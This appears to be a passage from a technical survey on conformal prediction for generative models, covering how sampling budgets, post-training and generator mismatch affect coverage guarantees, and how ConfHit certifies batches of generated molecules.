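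In Chen and colleagues' hardest task, some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025 had to write logical expressions linking the traits of parents and offspring. The models normally got one draw per valid answer. The researchers tripled the number of draws and, separately, varied two settings that control how random the output is.

| Model | Recovery, normal budget | Recovery, triple budget | Range across randomness settings |
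|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 9–17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 26% | 17–25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 37% | 46–50% |

Extra draws within a run can't remove anything already found, so the drop in Gemini's recovery must come from differences between runs. Gemini's recovery had a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points across the randomness settings. The table therefore shows no reliable gain from tripling the budget, but it doesn't show that more draws lower recovery.

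Chen and colleagues explain the small gains with a bound. If a generator produces h answers often and all the others with a combined probability of t, then N draws find at most h + Nt different valid answers on average. If there are 100 valid answers, h = 5 and t = 0.01, then 300 draws find at most eight of them on average.

This generator has poor recovery but perfect coverage, because its first draw is already acceptable. Real models showed the same pattern on the larger causal problems in *HypoSpace*, which have 160 valid graphs each. Every graph that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed was valid, but the models found only 58–72% of the valid graphs. Repetition raises the floor only when the answers a model gives most often are wrong, and *HypoSpace* doesn't measure how often that happens.

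Chen and colleagues had some success when they changed the request instead of the number of draws. When they asked for answers at each level of complexity in turn, recovery rose for four of seven models, by at most 9 points, but fell from 25.6% to 6.4% for DeepSeek-R1. They also divided the draws according to the true number of valid answers at each level, which a real user wouldn't know.

### How post-training changes the candidates

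Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer, or solve problems with checkable answers. Post-training usually raises the success rate of a single draw but can lower the chance that at least one of many draws succeeds.

As in the earlier example, this reversal happens if training raises the success rate on easy prompts but leaves it near zero on hard ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found such a reversal in real models. They studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Across six training algorithms, the trained models did better than their base models with few draws but worse with tens to hundreds. Making the trained models' output more random narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

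In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the base model solved 28.5% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench with one draw and 78.5% with 256, so its floor at K = 256 was 21.5%. Three reinforcement learning methods improved single-draw success but solved fewer problems than the base model at high K, so their floors there were higher. A fourth method, BBG, matched or exceeded the base model at 256 draws.

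The loss at large k depends on the training method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) used evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's parameters and favour those that score well. This improved single-draw accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems without that loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or destroy the correct answers that a base model already produces. If so, lowering the floor below the base model's requires something else, such as training on a stronger model's solutions.

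*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that success at large k is an imperfect measure of reasoning ability, partly because a model may reach the right final answer by luck. Such luck matters less for a coverage guarantee, because a lucky answer that passes the acceptance rule counts as acceptable.

These results concern training on checkable answers. For preference training, the evidence is mostly about diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed one model family through its training stages. The version trained to follow instructions lost most of its diversity during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The version trained to reason lost most of its diversity earlier, when it learned from worked examples. After that stage, it kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

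Lower diversity doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because a set needs only one correct answer, and the reasoning version was 92% accurate on GSM8K at that stage. A model in the same family, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity. Yet in the other studies, reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced success at large k, so diversity is a poor substitute for measuring coverage directly.

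### How post-training changes the scores

Many methods score an answer by how often the generator repeats it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was correct. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. When the most common answer made up about 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated.

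Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training objective, although they prove only part of the argument. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it would predict text better by moving some of that probability elsewhere. Training should therefore remove such errors if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that harder to tell, because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and doesn't correct these errors in the same way.

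Two other comparisons found similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw samples according to stated probabilities. In all three model families tested, the instruction-tuned models' samples were further from the target distribution than the base models' were. This included one family whose developers do not report using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

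However, overconfidence alone doesn't enlarge conformal sets. If tuning raises every score of 0.3 to 0.5 and every score of 0.6 to 0.9, and keeps all scores in the same order, calibration moves the threshold to match and the sets don't change. Sets grow when tuning mixes up the order of good and bad candidates or makes their scores equal. For example, a wrong answer that a model gives 20 times has the same frequency score as a right answer given 20 times. The calibration errors reported in these studies therefore don't measure how much larger the sets would be.

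### Letting users choose among k responses

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that preference training can waste extra samples. In their setting, users rank the possible responses to a prompt differently. A model offers k responses, and a rival offers one. The model wins with a user if that user likes any of its k responses at least as much as the rival's.

Nash learning from human feedback is a training method meant to produce a model that wins at least half of such comparisons when k = 1. If 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer B, the method produces a model that always gives A. A rival that offers B then wins with 49% of users, however many copies of A the model offers. Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there are cases like this in which the win rate stays arbitrarily close to one half.

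A model that gives A and B equally often would do much better. Three draws from it would include both responses 75% of the time, and its win rate against either rival would be about 94%.

Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there is a model whose k independent draws win at least k/(k+1) of the time against any rival, and that no method can guarantee a higher rate in general. Nine draws, for example, give a win rate of at least 90%. The proof uses a game with k + 1 players:

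1. Each player submits one response, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers that response to all the others.
2. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same model. Since the players are interchangeable and only one can win, each wins with probability at most 1/(k+1).
3. At equilibrium, no player can gain by switching models. So no rival can beat k draws from the equilibrium model more than 1/(k+1) of the time.

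They also show that a model meeting the guarantee for nine responses still wins at least 40% of the time if the user asks for only four, and at least 90% of the time with more than nine.

Unlike conformal coverage, this win rate is guaranteed for every prompt, averaged over users, but only if the model has been trained to equilibrium on the population's true preferences. No calibration step corrects the result if training falls short. For k above 1, there is no general proof that the usual self-play training, in which a model competes with copies of itself, converges to the equilibrium.

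### Comparisons that hold the task fixed

No published study appears to have deliberately weakened or misaligned a text generator and then measured conformal coverage while keeping the prompts, acceptance rule and sampling budget the same. None appears to have tested a generator explicitly described as "weakly aligned" either. The closest comparisons use tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

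*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2, measuring uncertainty by the size of their conformal sets. With the base model's prompt format, the chat versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters were more accurate than the base models but more uncertain. With the chat format, they were less accurate and more uncertain. So tuning can improve a model's top answer while making its scores less useful for building sets.

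*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, calibrating each separately. All three came within 0.2 percentage points of a 70% coverage target, and their sets averaged 5.3, 4.4 and 3.5 answers, respectively. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) replaced an image classifier with a weaker one on the same task, and the weaker one produced fewer single-label sets.

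These results agree with the theory about scores, but they can't test the floor. When a method can list every possible answer, the largest set always contains the right one, so the floor is zero. The studies of success at large k measure how often at least one draw succeeds, but they don't calibrate a set. The experiments of Li and colleagues and of Azizi do both, but their models differ in size, training data and post-training all at once.

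Researchers could test this directly by drawing the same number of candidates from a base model and its post-trained version, applying the same acceptance rule to both sets, and scoring both sets with each model's probabilities. Comparing the results would show how the source of the candidates affects the floor and how the source of the scores affects set size.

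## When does coverage depend on the generator matching the true distribution?

Inaccurate probabilities make a conformal method's sets larger, but they can push the coverage of a model-based method below its target.

### Adding up the generator's probabilities

The simplest model-based method, described earlier for the bug classifier, lists answers from most to least likely and stops when their probabilities add up to 1 − α. For text, the user samples many answers, groups them by meaning, and uses each group's share of the samples as its probability.

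Suppose an assistant answers questions about historical dates, and a user wants sets of answers that miss the right date at most 5% of the time (α = 0.05). On a typical question, 60% of the samples give one date, 35% give another, and the remaining 5% are scattered. The user returns the first two dates, which have a combined stated probability of 95%. But on questions like this, the most common date is right 60% of the time and the second most common only 10% of the time. The set therefore misses the right date 30% of the time, six times the target rate. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only estimates the same wrong probabilities more precisely.

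A user who checked only the most common answer would find nothing wrong, since its stated probability of 60% matches its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this property, called confidence calibration. It doesn't ensure that a set of several answers has the right coverage. For that, among all the questions where the set's stated probabilities add up to 95%, the set must contain the right answer 95% of the time.

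Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the true distribution on every question. A generator that always assigns 50% probability to each of two answers is calibrated if each is right half the time, even though every question has only one right answer. The resulting guarantee holds on average over questions, like the marginal guarantee.

With judged questions, the user could repair the stopping rule by conformal calibration. They would record the running total of probability at which the right date enters the list for each question, then set the stopping point at the usual ranked value of these totals. In this example the stopping point would have to be well above 95%, so the sets would include many of the scattered dates. If the samples miss the right date on more than 5% of questions, no stopping point can give 95% coverage, because of the sampling-failure floor.

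### Measuring the mismatch

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. When the outcomes can be listed, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome.

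In the example, the generator gives 60% to the first date, 35% to the second and 5% to all others together, while the true figures are 60%, 10% and 30%. The differences are 0, 25 and 25 percentage points, so the distance is 0.25. A set's true coverage is at least its stated coverage minus this distance, which here is 95% − 25% = 70%. The example is a worst case because the user returned the set on which the two distributions differ most.

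A user can't normally calculate this distance, because that requires knowing the true distribution. A bound based on it shows what a model-based guarantee depends on, but the user can't work out from it how much coverage to expect.

### Generating errors instead of answers

*Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (Tian and Shen, 2026) uses a generator to predict how wrong a model's answer is likely to be. The method has four steps.

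1. Take one answer from the model for each judged prompt, and score how much it differs from the reference answer.
2. Train a second generator on these prompts and scores, so that it can produce plausible scores for any prompt.
3. For a new prompt, draw m scores from the second generator, and find the value that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed.
4. Return every possible answer that differs from the model's answer by no more than this value.

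They prove that, for a new prompt x,

| coverage at x − (1 − α) | ≤ ε + τ

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2mε²) − β. Here τ is a tolerance for the total variation distance between the true and generated scores, and β limits the chance that the distance exceeds it. The other term, ε, is the error from using m draws instead of the whole generated distribution. The user can make ε small by drawing more. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the exponential term is about 1.3%. If τ is 0.08, a 90% target then gives a coverage of at least 77%, except with probability 1.3% plus β.

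In the proof, replacing the true score distribution with the generated one changes the probability of any event by at most τ, by the definition of the distance. Replacing the generated distribution with m draws from it adds an error of at most ε, by a standard inequality for random samples.

The bound depends on the distribution of scores, not of answers, and a score is a single number, so it is easier to model than a sentence. The second generator can also be accurate when the answering model is poor. If the answering model is badly wrong on half of the questions of some kind, the second generator can learn from the judged cases to produce large scores for such questions.

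The advantage over ordinary conformal prediction is that the bound applies to each prompt. Tian and Shen tested their method on five datasets with numerical answers, using a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 89–91%, and the intervals were about 10–27% shorter than those of split conformal prediction. They also divided the inputs from a dataset on US medical spending into ten groups. In the worst-covered group, split conformal prediction covered 15% of cases and their method covered 80%, still short of the target.

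The theory doesn't show that τ is small for text. For diffusion models, which Tian and Shen use as generators, the bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−r/(d+1+2r)). Here n is the number of judged cases, d is the number of input features, and r measures how smooth the score distribution is. With d = 8 and r = 2, halving the bound takes about 90 times as many cases. Their question-answering test represents each question with 4,096 numbers, so with the same r, halving the bound would take about 2^2050 times as many cases. The real error may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but only testing can establish that.

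### What an extra calibration step restores

Tian and Shen therefore hold back more judged cases as a validation set. They try several nominal error levels and choose the largest one that gives the desired coverage on these cases. For instance, suppose the user wants 90% coverage. If sets built for 90% contain the right answer in only 84% of validation cases, and sets built for 95% contain it in 90%, the user builds all later sets for 95%.

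This brings average coverage back close to the target. But every prompt gets the same adjustment, so some may still have too little coverage and others too much.

The step is very close to conformal prediction. The sets never shrink as the nominal coverage rises, so the user could choose the level at which they contain the right answer in ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n validation cases. That would make the marginal guarantee distribution-free, and the second generator would affect only the size of the sets and how much coverage varies across prompts. Without the n+1 and the rounding up, the coverage is only approximately right.

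The adjustment also can't always raise coverage enough. In a comparison of score generators on the same five datasets, average coverage was 89–91% with diffusion models but only 59–77% with generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. Tian and Shen don't state whether they applied the validation step to the adversarial networks, and it might not have helped. If a generator produces almost the same score every time for a given prompt, the largest of 1,000 draws is hardly larger than the typical one, so even the highest nominal level gives a set that is too small.

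Validation also requires judged cases that represent the new prompts. A team without them can reweight old cases by an estimated density ratio, but coverage then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Calibrating in a latent space

*Conformal Reliability* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption for a different purpose, which is to measure how bad a model's output might plausibly be. For example, a captioning model might usually describe a photograph correctly as a man playing the guitar, but occasionally as a man pointing a gun. The method builds a set that contains the model's own output with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and searches it for the member that matches the image or the reference least well.

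To make the search practical, the method trains an encoder that compresses each output into a short list of numbers (a latent code) and a decoder that turns codes back into outputs. For each prompt, a regression model predicts a region of likely codes. The calibration step measures how far each calibration code lies outside its region, takes the usual ranked value of these distances, and expands every region by that amount. The expanded region contains the new output's code with probability at least 1 − α, and the guarantee up to this point is distribution-free.

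They then decode the whole region into a set of outputs. The guarantee carries over to this set only if, for every prompt, outputs that have been encoded and then decoded have the same distribution as the original outputs. Suppose the decoder loses detail and turns the code for the gun caption into a harmless caption about a man holding something. Then the decoded set doesn't contain the caption the model produced, even if the region contains its code.

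Gao and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated data by evaluating the encoder and decoder at different stages of training. The target was 90%.

| Passes through the training data | Coverage of the model's output |
|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7% |
| 10 | 88.3% |
| 100 | 89.7% |
| 183 (best version) | 89.2% |
| 300 | 89.6% |

In the simulation, coverage failed early in training, when the reconstruction error was large, and stayed close to the target once the error was small. This was an easy test because each output and each code consisted of two numbers. In the captioning experiments, codes of 50 numbers had to represent descriptions of 768 numbers, so the simulation is weak evidence that the assumption holds there.

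A mismatch can also raise coverage. With one training setting, the regions contained 88.8% of the codes, but the decoded sets contained 99.5% of the outputs and were about 4.5 times as large as with the preferred setting. Decoding can expand a region enough to include outputs whose codes lie outside it.

Even with a perfect decoder, a set can meet the guarantee without containing a correct answer. If a captioning model calls every horse a dog, a set that contains only captions about dogs can have 90% coverage in this sense. Searching for the worst member can still reveal the problem, because all those captions will match the image poorly. In the experiments, the search also changed the order of four captioning models, because BLIP-base had the lowest average similarity between image and caption but the best worst-case score.

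### Regions that can grow

For outputs such as positions or measurements, conformal methods can guarantee coverage even when the generator misses part of the true distribution. Zhendong Wang and four co-authors introduced one such method, probabilistic conformal prediction, in 2022. It draws K samples for each input and scores the true outcome by its distance to the nearest sample. The returned set is the union of balls around the samples, with a radius equal to the usual conformal quantile of the calibration scores. The guarantee requires only that the calibration and test data be exchangeable.

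Suppose a quantity always falls within 0.2 of +5 or within 0.2 of −5, equally often, but the generator has learned only the positive half. A user who trusted the generator and returned the middle 90% of its distribution would cover about 45% of outcomes.

With probabilistic conformal prediction, about half of the calibration scores are below 0.4, and the rest are close to 10. For 90% coverage, the threshold must fall among the large scores, so the radius is about 10. The set stretches from roughly −5 to 15 and contains 90% of the outcomes, although almost all of that range is empty.

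More draws would help only if the generator sometimes produced values near −5. Zheng and Zhu derive the coverage for outcomes in well-separated clusters. If cluster j contains a share p_j of the true outcomes and a share g_j of the generator's draws, then with k draws and any radius too small to bridge the gaps,

coverage = 1 − Σ p_j (1 − g_j)^k.

For the example, this gives:

| Share of draws near −5 | Draws | Coverage with a radius of 0.4 | Radius needed for 90% |
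|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 96.9% | below 0.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 61.3% | about 10 |
| 5% | 32 | 90.3% | about 0.4 |
| 0% | any number | 50% | about 10 |

This is why the adaptive sampling method CASA can shrink the sets so much. Suppose the gaps between clusters are at least R times as wide as the clusters, outcomes have d dimensions, and the average budget is B draws. Zheng and Zhu, who propose the method, prove that if a fixed number of draws is too few for a small radius but a better allocation is enough, the adaptive sets are on average at most B/R^d times as large as the fixed-draw sets. With B = 5, R = 10 and d = 2, that is at most one-twentieth of the size. They acknowledge that no allocation can make up for a generator that never samples a relevant cluster.

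Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, change the shape of the region instead, because they object to probabilistic conformal prediction putting an equally large ball around every sample, including outliers. Their method, CP4Gen, groups the samples into clusters and surrounds each cluster with an ellipsoid that reflects the cluster's spread and share of the samples. If every sample is its own cluster, the method reduces to probabilistic conformal prediction. Fewer clusters give simpler sets. A wind farm operator can plan more easily for a wind speed between 10 and 20 metres per second than for four separate ranges with small gaps between them.

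A better-shaped prediction set doesn't make up for missing draws. In one of Zheng and Zhu's simulations, a single cluster gradually splits into four as the input changes. With about five draws per input, the average set size was 3.29 for probabilistic conformal prediction, 2.55 for CP4Gen and 1.54 for CASA.

Growing the region maintains coverage only on average across inputs. Suppose that 16% of inputs have the two-sided outcomes described above, and the generator is accurate on the rest. The generator then misses 8% of all outcomes, which is within the 10% allowance, so the calibrated radius stays small, but the sets cover at most half of the outcomes on the two-sided inputs. The method of Tian and Shen could widen the sets on those inputs alone, if its second generator learned from the judged cases that errors there are close to either 0 or 10.

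### Why a list of programs cannot grow

A list of sampled programs can't be enlarged by increasing a radius, as a region can. Zheng and Zhu had this problem when they applied their allocation rule to short answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that answers questions about images. A ball around a discrete answer contains only that answer, so they returned a list of the more frequent answers instead. Even 24 samples included an acceptable answer for only about 88% of questions about text in photographs and 85% of questions that required outside knowledge. They therefore set lower targets of 80% and 75% for these questions, compared with 90% for taxi positions and protein backbone angles.

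One can define a region around a text, such as every program within ten edits of a sampled one. A large enough region will contain a working program, but the user would have to search through an enormous number of broken ones to find it. A taxi dispatcher can act on an approximate position on a map, whereas a program that is close to a working one may be useless. Tian and Shen's sets have the same limitation for text, since they contain every sentence within a certain distance of the model's answer. So in their question-answering test, they used the predicted scores to flag doubtful answers rather than to offer the user alternatives.

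## Can a batch be certified when nobody can check the new candidates?

Most of the methods described so far require checking candidates that the generator has produced for the calibration prompts. A test suite can check thousands of programs in minutes, but checking a generated molecule requires making it in a laboratory and measuring what it does. A drug discovery team hopes a guarantee will reduce this expense.

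*ConfHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) presents ConfHit, a method that calibrates on molecules the laboratory tested in earlier projects. Given a batch of generated molecules, ConfHit either certifies that the batch contains at least one hit, a molecule with the desired property, or returns "not confident enough". It can also shrink a certified batch.

In exchange, Laghuvarapu and colleagues have to assume covariate shift, which means that old and generated molecules may differ in which structures appear and how often, but a given structure has the same chance of being active wherever it came from. They consider this reasonable because a molecule's structure determines its biological properties. The assumption would fail if, for example, the old labels came from a different laboratory test.

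### Weighting the old molecules

The correction for covariate shift uses the density ratio w(x), which is how common structure x is among generated molecules divided by how common it is among old ones. If a team's old molecules are 80% kind A and 20% kind B, and the generator produces 40% A and 60% B, then w is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B.

Suppose a team has 20 old molecules that turned out to be inactive, 16 of kind A and 4 of kind B, and one generated molecule of kind B. A model predicts the activity of all 21, and the generated molecule ranks second, just below an old one of kind B. If the generated molecule were inactive and came from the same source as the others, it would have a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of ranking first or second. This is below α = 0.1, so the team would declare a hit.

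With weights, the p-value is the share of the total weight held by the candidate and the molecules ranked above it. The 21 molecules have a total weight of 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 + 3 = 23, and the top two have a combined weight of 6, so the p-value is 6/23, or 26%. The team can no longer declare a hit, because inactive molecules of kind B with high predictions are more common among generated molecules than in the archive. Even if the candidate ranked first, its p-value would be 3/23, or 13%.

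Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the theory behind this calculation. They call random quantities weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = w₁(v₁) × … × wₙ(vₙ) × g(v₁, …, vₙ),

where g doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the old cases have weight 1 and the new ones have weight w(x). Given the values but not which case each one belongs to, the new case takes each value with a probability proportional to its w.

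They tested the weighting by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements. With a 90% target and a shifted test set, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and used its odds, so they needed no labels for the new cases.

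Weighting reduces the information in the calibration set. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw². For the 20 old molecules this is 400/40, so they carry about as much information as 10 unweighted ones. If the generator produces structures that never occur among the old molecules, their weight is infinite and the old molecules provide no evidence about them.

ConfHit tests the hypothesis that the new molecules are inactive, so it compares them only with inactive old ones. The weights stay the same because a structure's chance of being inactive is the same in both sources. The density ratio between the sources among inactive molecules is therefore the overall ratio times a constant, which cancels out of the p-value.

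### A p-value for "this batch contains no hit"

To test a whole batch, Laghuvarapu and colleagues compare it with batches formed by reshuffling old and new molecules:

1. Give the batch a score, such as the highest predicted activity among its k molecules.
2. Pool these k molecules with the inactive old ones, and shuffle the pool at random so that another k molecules take the place of the batch. Repeat this many times (2,000 in the experiments).
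3. Weight each arrangement, including the real one, by the product of w over the k molecules in the batch's place.
4. The p-value is the combined weight of the arrangements that score at least as high as the real batch, divided by the weight of all the arrangements.

If the p-value is at most α, ConfHit certifies the batch.

In an example with equal weights, there are 95 inactive old molecules and a batch of five new ones. If the best new molecule has the highest prediction of all 100, a shuffle scores as high as the real batch only if it puts that molecule in the batch. This happens in 5% of shuffles, so the p-value is 5%. If one old molecule has a higher prediction, the p-value is 9.8%, and if two do, it is 14.4%. At α = 0.1, the batch can therefore be certified only if at most one old molecule has a higher prediction than the best new one.

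The proof is a weighted version of the usual rank argument. Suppose the batch contains no hit. If we know which molecules are in the pool but not which of them are new, the probability of each arrangement is proportional to its weight. The probability is therefore at most α that the real arrangement is among the highest-scoring ones that together hold at most a share α of the total weight. This bound holds for any number of shuffles and any score fixed in advance, so a poor prediction model leads to fewer certificates but doesn't invalidate them.

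Because the molecules' weights multiply, small differences between molecules become large differences between batches. In the two-kind example, an arrangement with five kind-B molecules in the batch's place counts 6⁵ = 7,776 times as much as one with five kind-A molecules.

### Finding the smallest certified batch

A team would rather make four molecules than fifteen. ConfHit therefore calculates a p-value for the first molecule, the first two, the first three and so on. It then replaces each p-value with the largest one from that point onwards, so that the sequence never rises. The team gets the first k molecules, for the smallest k whose adjusted p-value is at most α. For instance:

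| Molecules tested | Original p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| First 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| First 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At α = 0.1, the team makes the first four molecules. This choice follows the equation in Laghuvarapu and colleagues' proof, but their pseudocode selects the largest k that passes. Since the adjusted p-values never rise as k increases, that rule would return either the whole batch or nothing, which doesn't match the small sets in their results.

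The five tests at the 10% level don't need the usual correction for multiple testing because their hypotheses are nested: if the first three molecules contain no hit, neither do the first two. Suppose the first hit is the fourth molecule. The returned set can lack a hit only if the procedure stops at one, two or three molecules. Because the adjusted p-values never rise, stopping that early means that the third p-value is at most α. The hypothesis it tests, that the first three molecules contain no hit, is true, so this happens with probability at most α. The same argument works wherever the first hit is, and if there is no hit, it applies to the last p-value.

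The adjustment also means that ConfHit returns a set only when it can certify the entire batch. With the highest prediction as the score, a few poor molecules at the end of the batch can raise the last p-value enough that the team gets no certificate. The team can't avoid this by sorting the molecules by predicted activity first, because the test of the first two would then compare the best two of fifteen with two typical old molecules, and its p-value would be too small.

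### Tests with computed labels

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested ConfHit on two tasks with five generators. In the first task, the generator modified a molecule to give it a property it lacked, either binding to the dopamine receptor DRD2 or a high score for drug-likeness (QED). In the second, it designed a molecule to bind to a given pocket in a protein. Computer programs, rather than laboratory tests, provided the labels. In the protein pocket task, a molecule counted as a hit if the docking program AutoDock Vina calculated a binding energy below −7.5 kilocalories per mole.

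The table shows the results at α = 0.1 for the largest batches tested in each task. The average size leaves out empty sets.

| Task | Generator | N | Empty sets | Average size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein pockets | TargetDiff | 15 | 15.0% | 4.7 | 11.2% |
| Protein pockets | MolCRAFT | 15 | 16.0% | 4.3 | 11.1% |
| Protein pockets | DecompDiff | 15 | 8.3% | 4.3 | 9.6% |
| DRD2 | HGraph2Graph | 7 | 53.0% | 3.1 | 3.6% |
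| DRD2 | Self-Edit | 7 | 46.6% | 3.1 | 11.8% |
| Drug-likeness | HGraph2Graph | 7 | 56.6% | 2.5 | 10.4% |
| Drug-likeness | Self-Edit | 7 | 56.7% | 2.1 | 18.2% |

For protein pockets, ConfHit returned a set in at least 84% of cases and reduced 15 molecules to between four and five. The baseline, a Bonferroni correction that tests each molecule separately at α/N (here 0.0067), returned empty sets for nearly all pockets. Part of the difference arises because Bonferroni has to identify a particular molecule as a hit, which is harder than showing that the batch contains at least one, as ConfHit does.

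Most of the error rates are at most about one percentage point above the target, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues describe the error control as strict. But Self-Edit on drug-likeness had an error rate of 18.2%, well above the target, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points over five runs. At α = 0.2, the same combination had an error rate of 26.9%. In theory, such an excess can't occur when the weights are correct, so errors in the estimated weights are a likely cause.

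The percentages for the first task also leave out the inputs on which the generators did worst. The researchers drew up to 50 molecules per input and discarded invalid ones, duplicates and those unlike the old molecules. They kept only inputs with enough molecules left.

Giving every molecule a weight of 1 pushed error rates above the target for TargetDiff on protein pockets and Self-Edit in the first task, especially at strict targets. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, found a similar effect with laboratory measurements. They predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and tested the predictions on molecules whose core structures, or scaffolds, were absent from the training data. With the same model, test molecules and 90% target, calibrating on familiar scaffolds gave 84.1% coverage, and calibrating on new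 ones gave 90.4%. But calibrating on new scaffolds requires new measurements, which ConfHit is designed to avoid. The loss of coverage didn't occur on a second task, predicting whether a molecule enters the brain, where coverage stayed above 90% with both kinds of calibration.

In another test, Laghuvarapu and colleagues degraded the model that predicts activity by adding random noise to its predictions or by reversing them so that the least promising molecules looked best. They report that error stayed below the target, but certificates became rarer or sets larger. With the same predictions, error was far above the target for a rival rule that skipped calibration and put the predicted success rate into the formula for independent draws.

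### What a certificate means when hits are rare

ConfHit limits the chance that a batch without a hit gets a certificate. A team about to pay for synthesis wants to know the chance that a certified batch has no hit. These two probabilities can be very different when the generator is weak.

Suppose that 5% of a generator's batches of 15 molecules contain a hit, which means about one hit per 300 molecules. Suppose also that ConfHit certifies 70% of the batches with a hit and 10% of those without, which is close to what Laghuvarapu and colleagues measured for TargetDiff at N = 15 and α = 0.1. Of 1,000 batches, 50 contain a hit, and ConfHit certifies 35 of them. It also certifies 95 of the 950 batches without a hit, so 95 of the 130 certified batches contain no hit.

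Three different probabilities describe this result:

- P(certified | no hit) = 95/950 = 10%. The guarantee for whole batches limits this probability.
- P(certified and no hit) = 95/1,000 = 9.5%. The guarantee for the shortened sets limits this one.
- P(no hit | certified) = 95/130 = 73%. Neither guarantee limits this one.

Both guarantees hold, yet almost three-quarters of the certified batches are worthless. With the same 70% and 10%, the result depends on the generator as follows:

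| Batches with a hit | Certified, out of 1,000 | Certified without a hit | P(no hit given certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 5% | 130 | 95 | 73% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 640 | 10 | 1.6% |

In the first row, where the generator can't produce a hit, a method calibrated on verdicts about the generator's own output would always abstain. ConfHit doesn't use such verdicts, so it may certify up to 10% of that generator's batches.

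The share of batches that get a certificate is a useful warning, and a team can calculate it without any new measurements. Since P(certified and no hit) is at most α,

P(no hit | certified) ≤ α / P(certified).

If ConfHit certifies 85% of batches at α = 0.1, at most about 12% of the certificates are false on average. If it certifies only 13%, the limit rises to 77%, so most of the certificates could be false. These limits, like the guarantee itself, depend on accurate weights.

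Laghuvarapu and colleagues use the same reasoning to divide a fixed laboratory budget among several projects. They estimate that the share of projects that will get a set containing a hit is at least 1 − α minus the share of empty sets. In the example with rare hits, this gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.87 = 0.03, or 3%, and the true figure is 3.5%. In their experiments, the actual share was consistently higher than the estimate. They call the procedure a heuristic because it tries several values of α and keeps the one that looks best.

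The ConfHit experiments don't test the case where hits are rare. With DecompDiff as the generator, α = 0.5 and N = 15, ConfHit returned a set for every protein pocket. These sets averaged 1.7 molecules, and 72% of them contained a hit, so hits by this docking criterion were common.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Conformal selection addresses the team's question more directly. It gives each molecule a conformal p-value, then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide how many to select. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of inactive molecules among those selected (counted as zero if none are selected). This rate is the closest standard measure to P(no hit | certified), although it concerns single molecules rather than batches.

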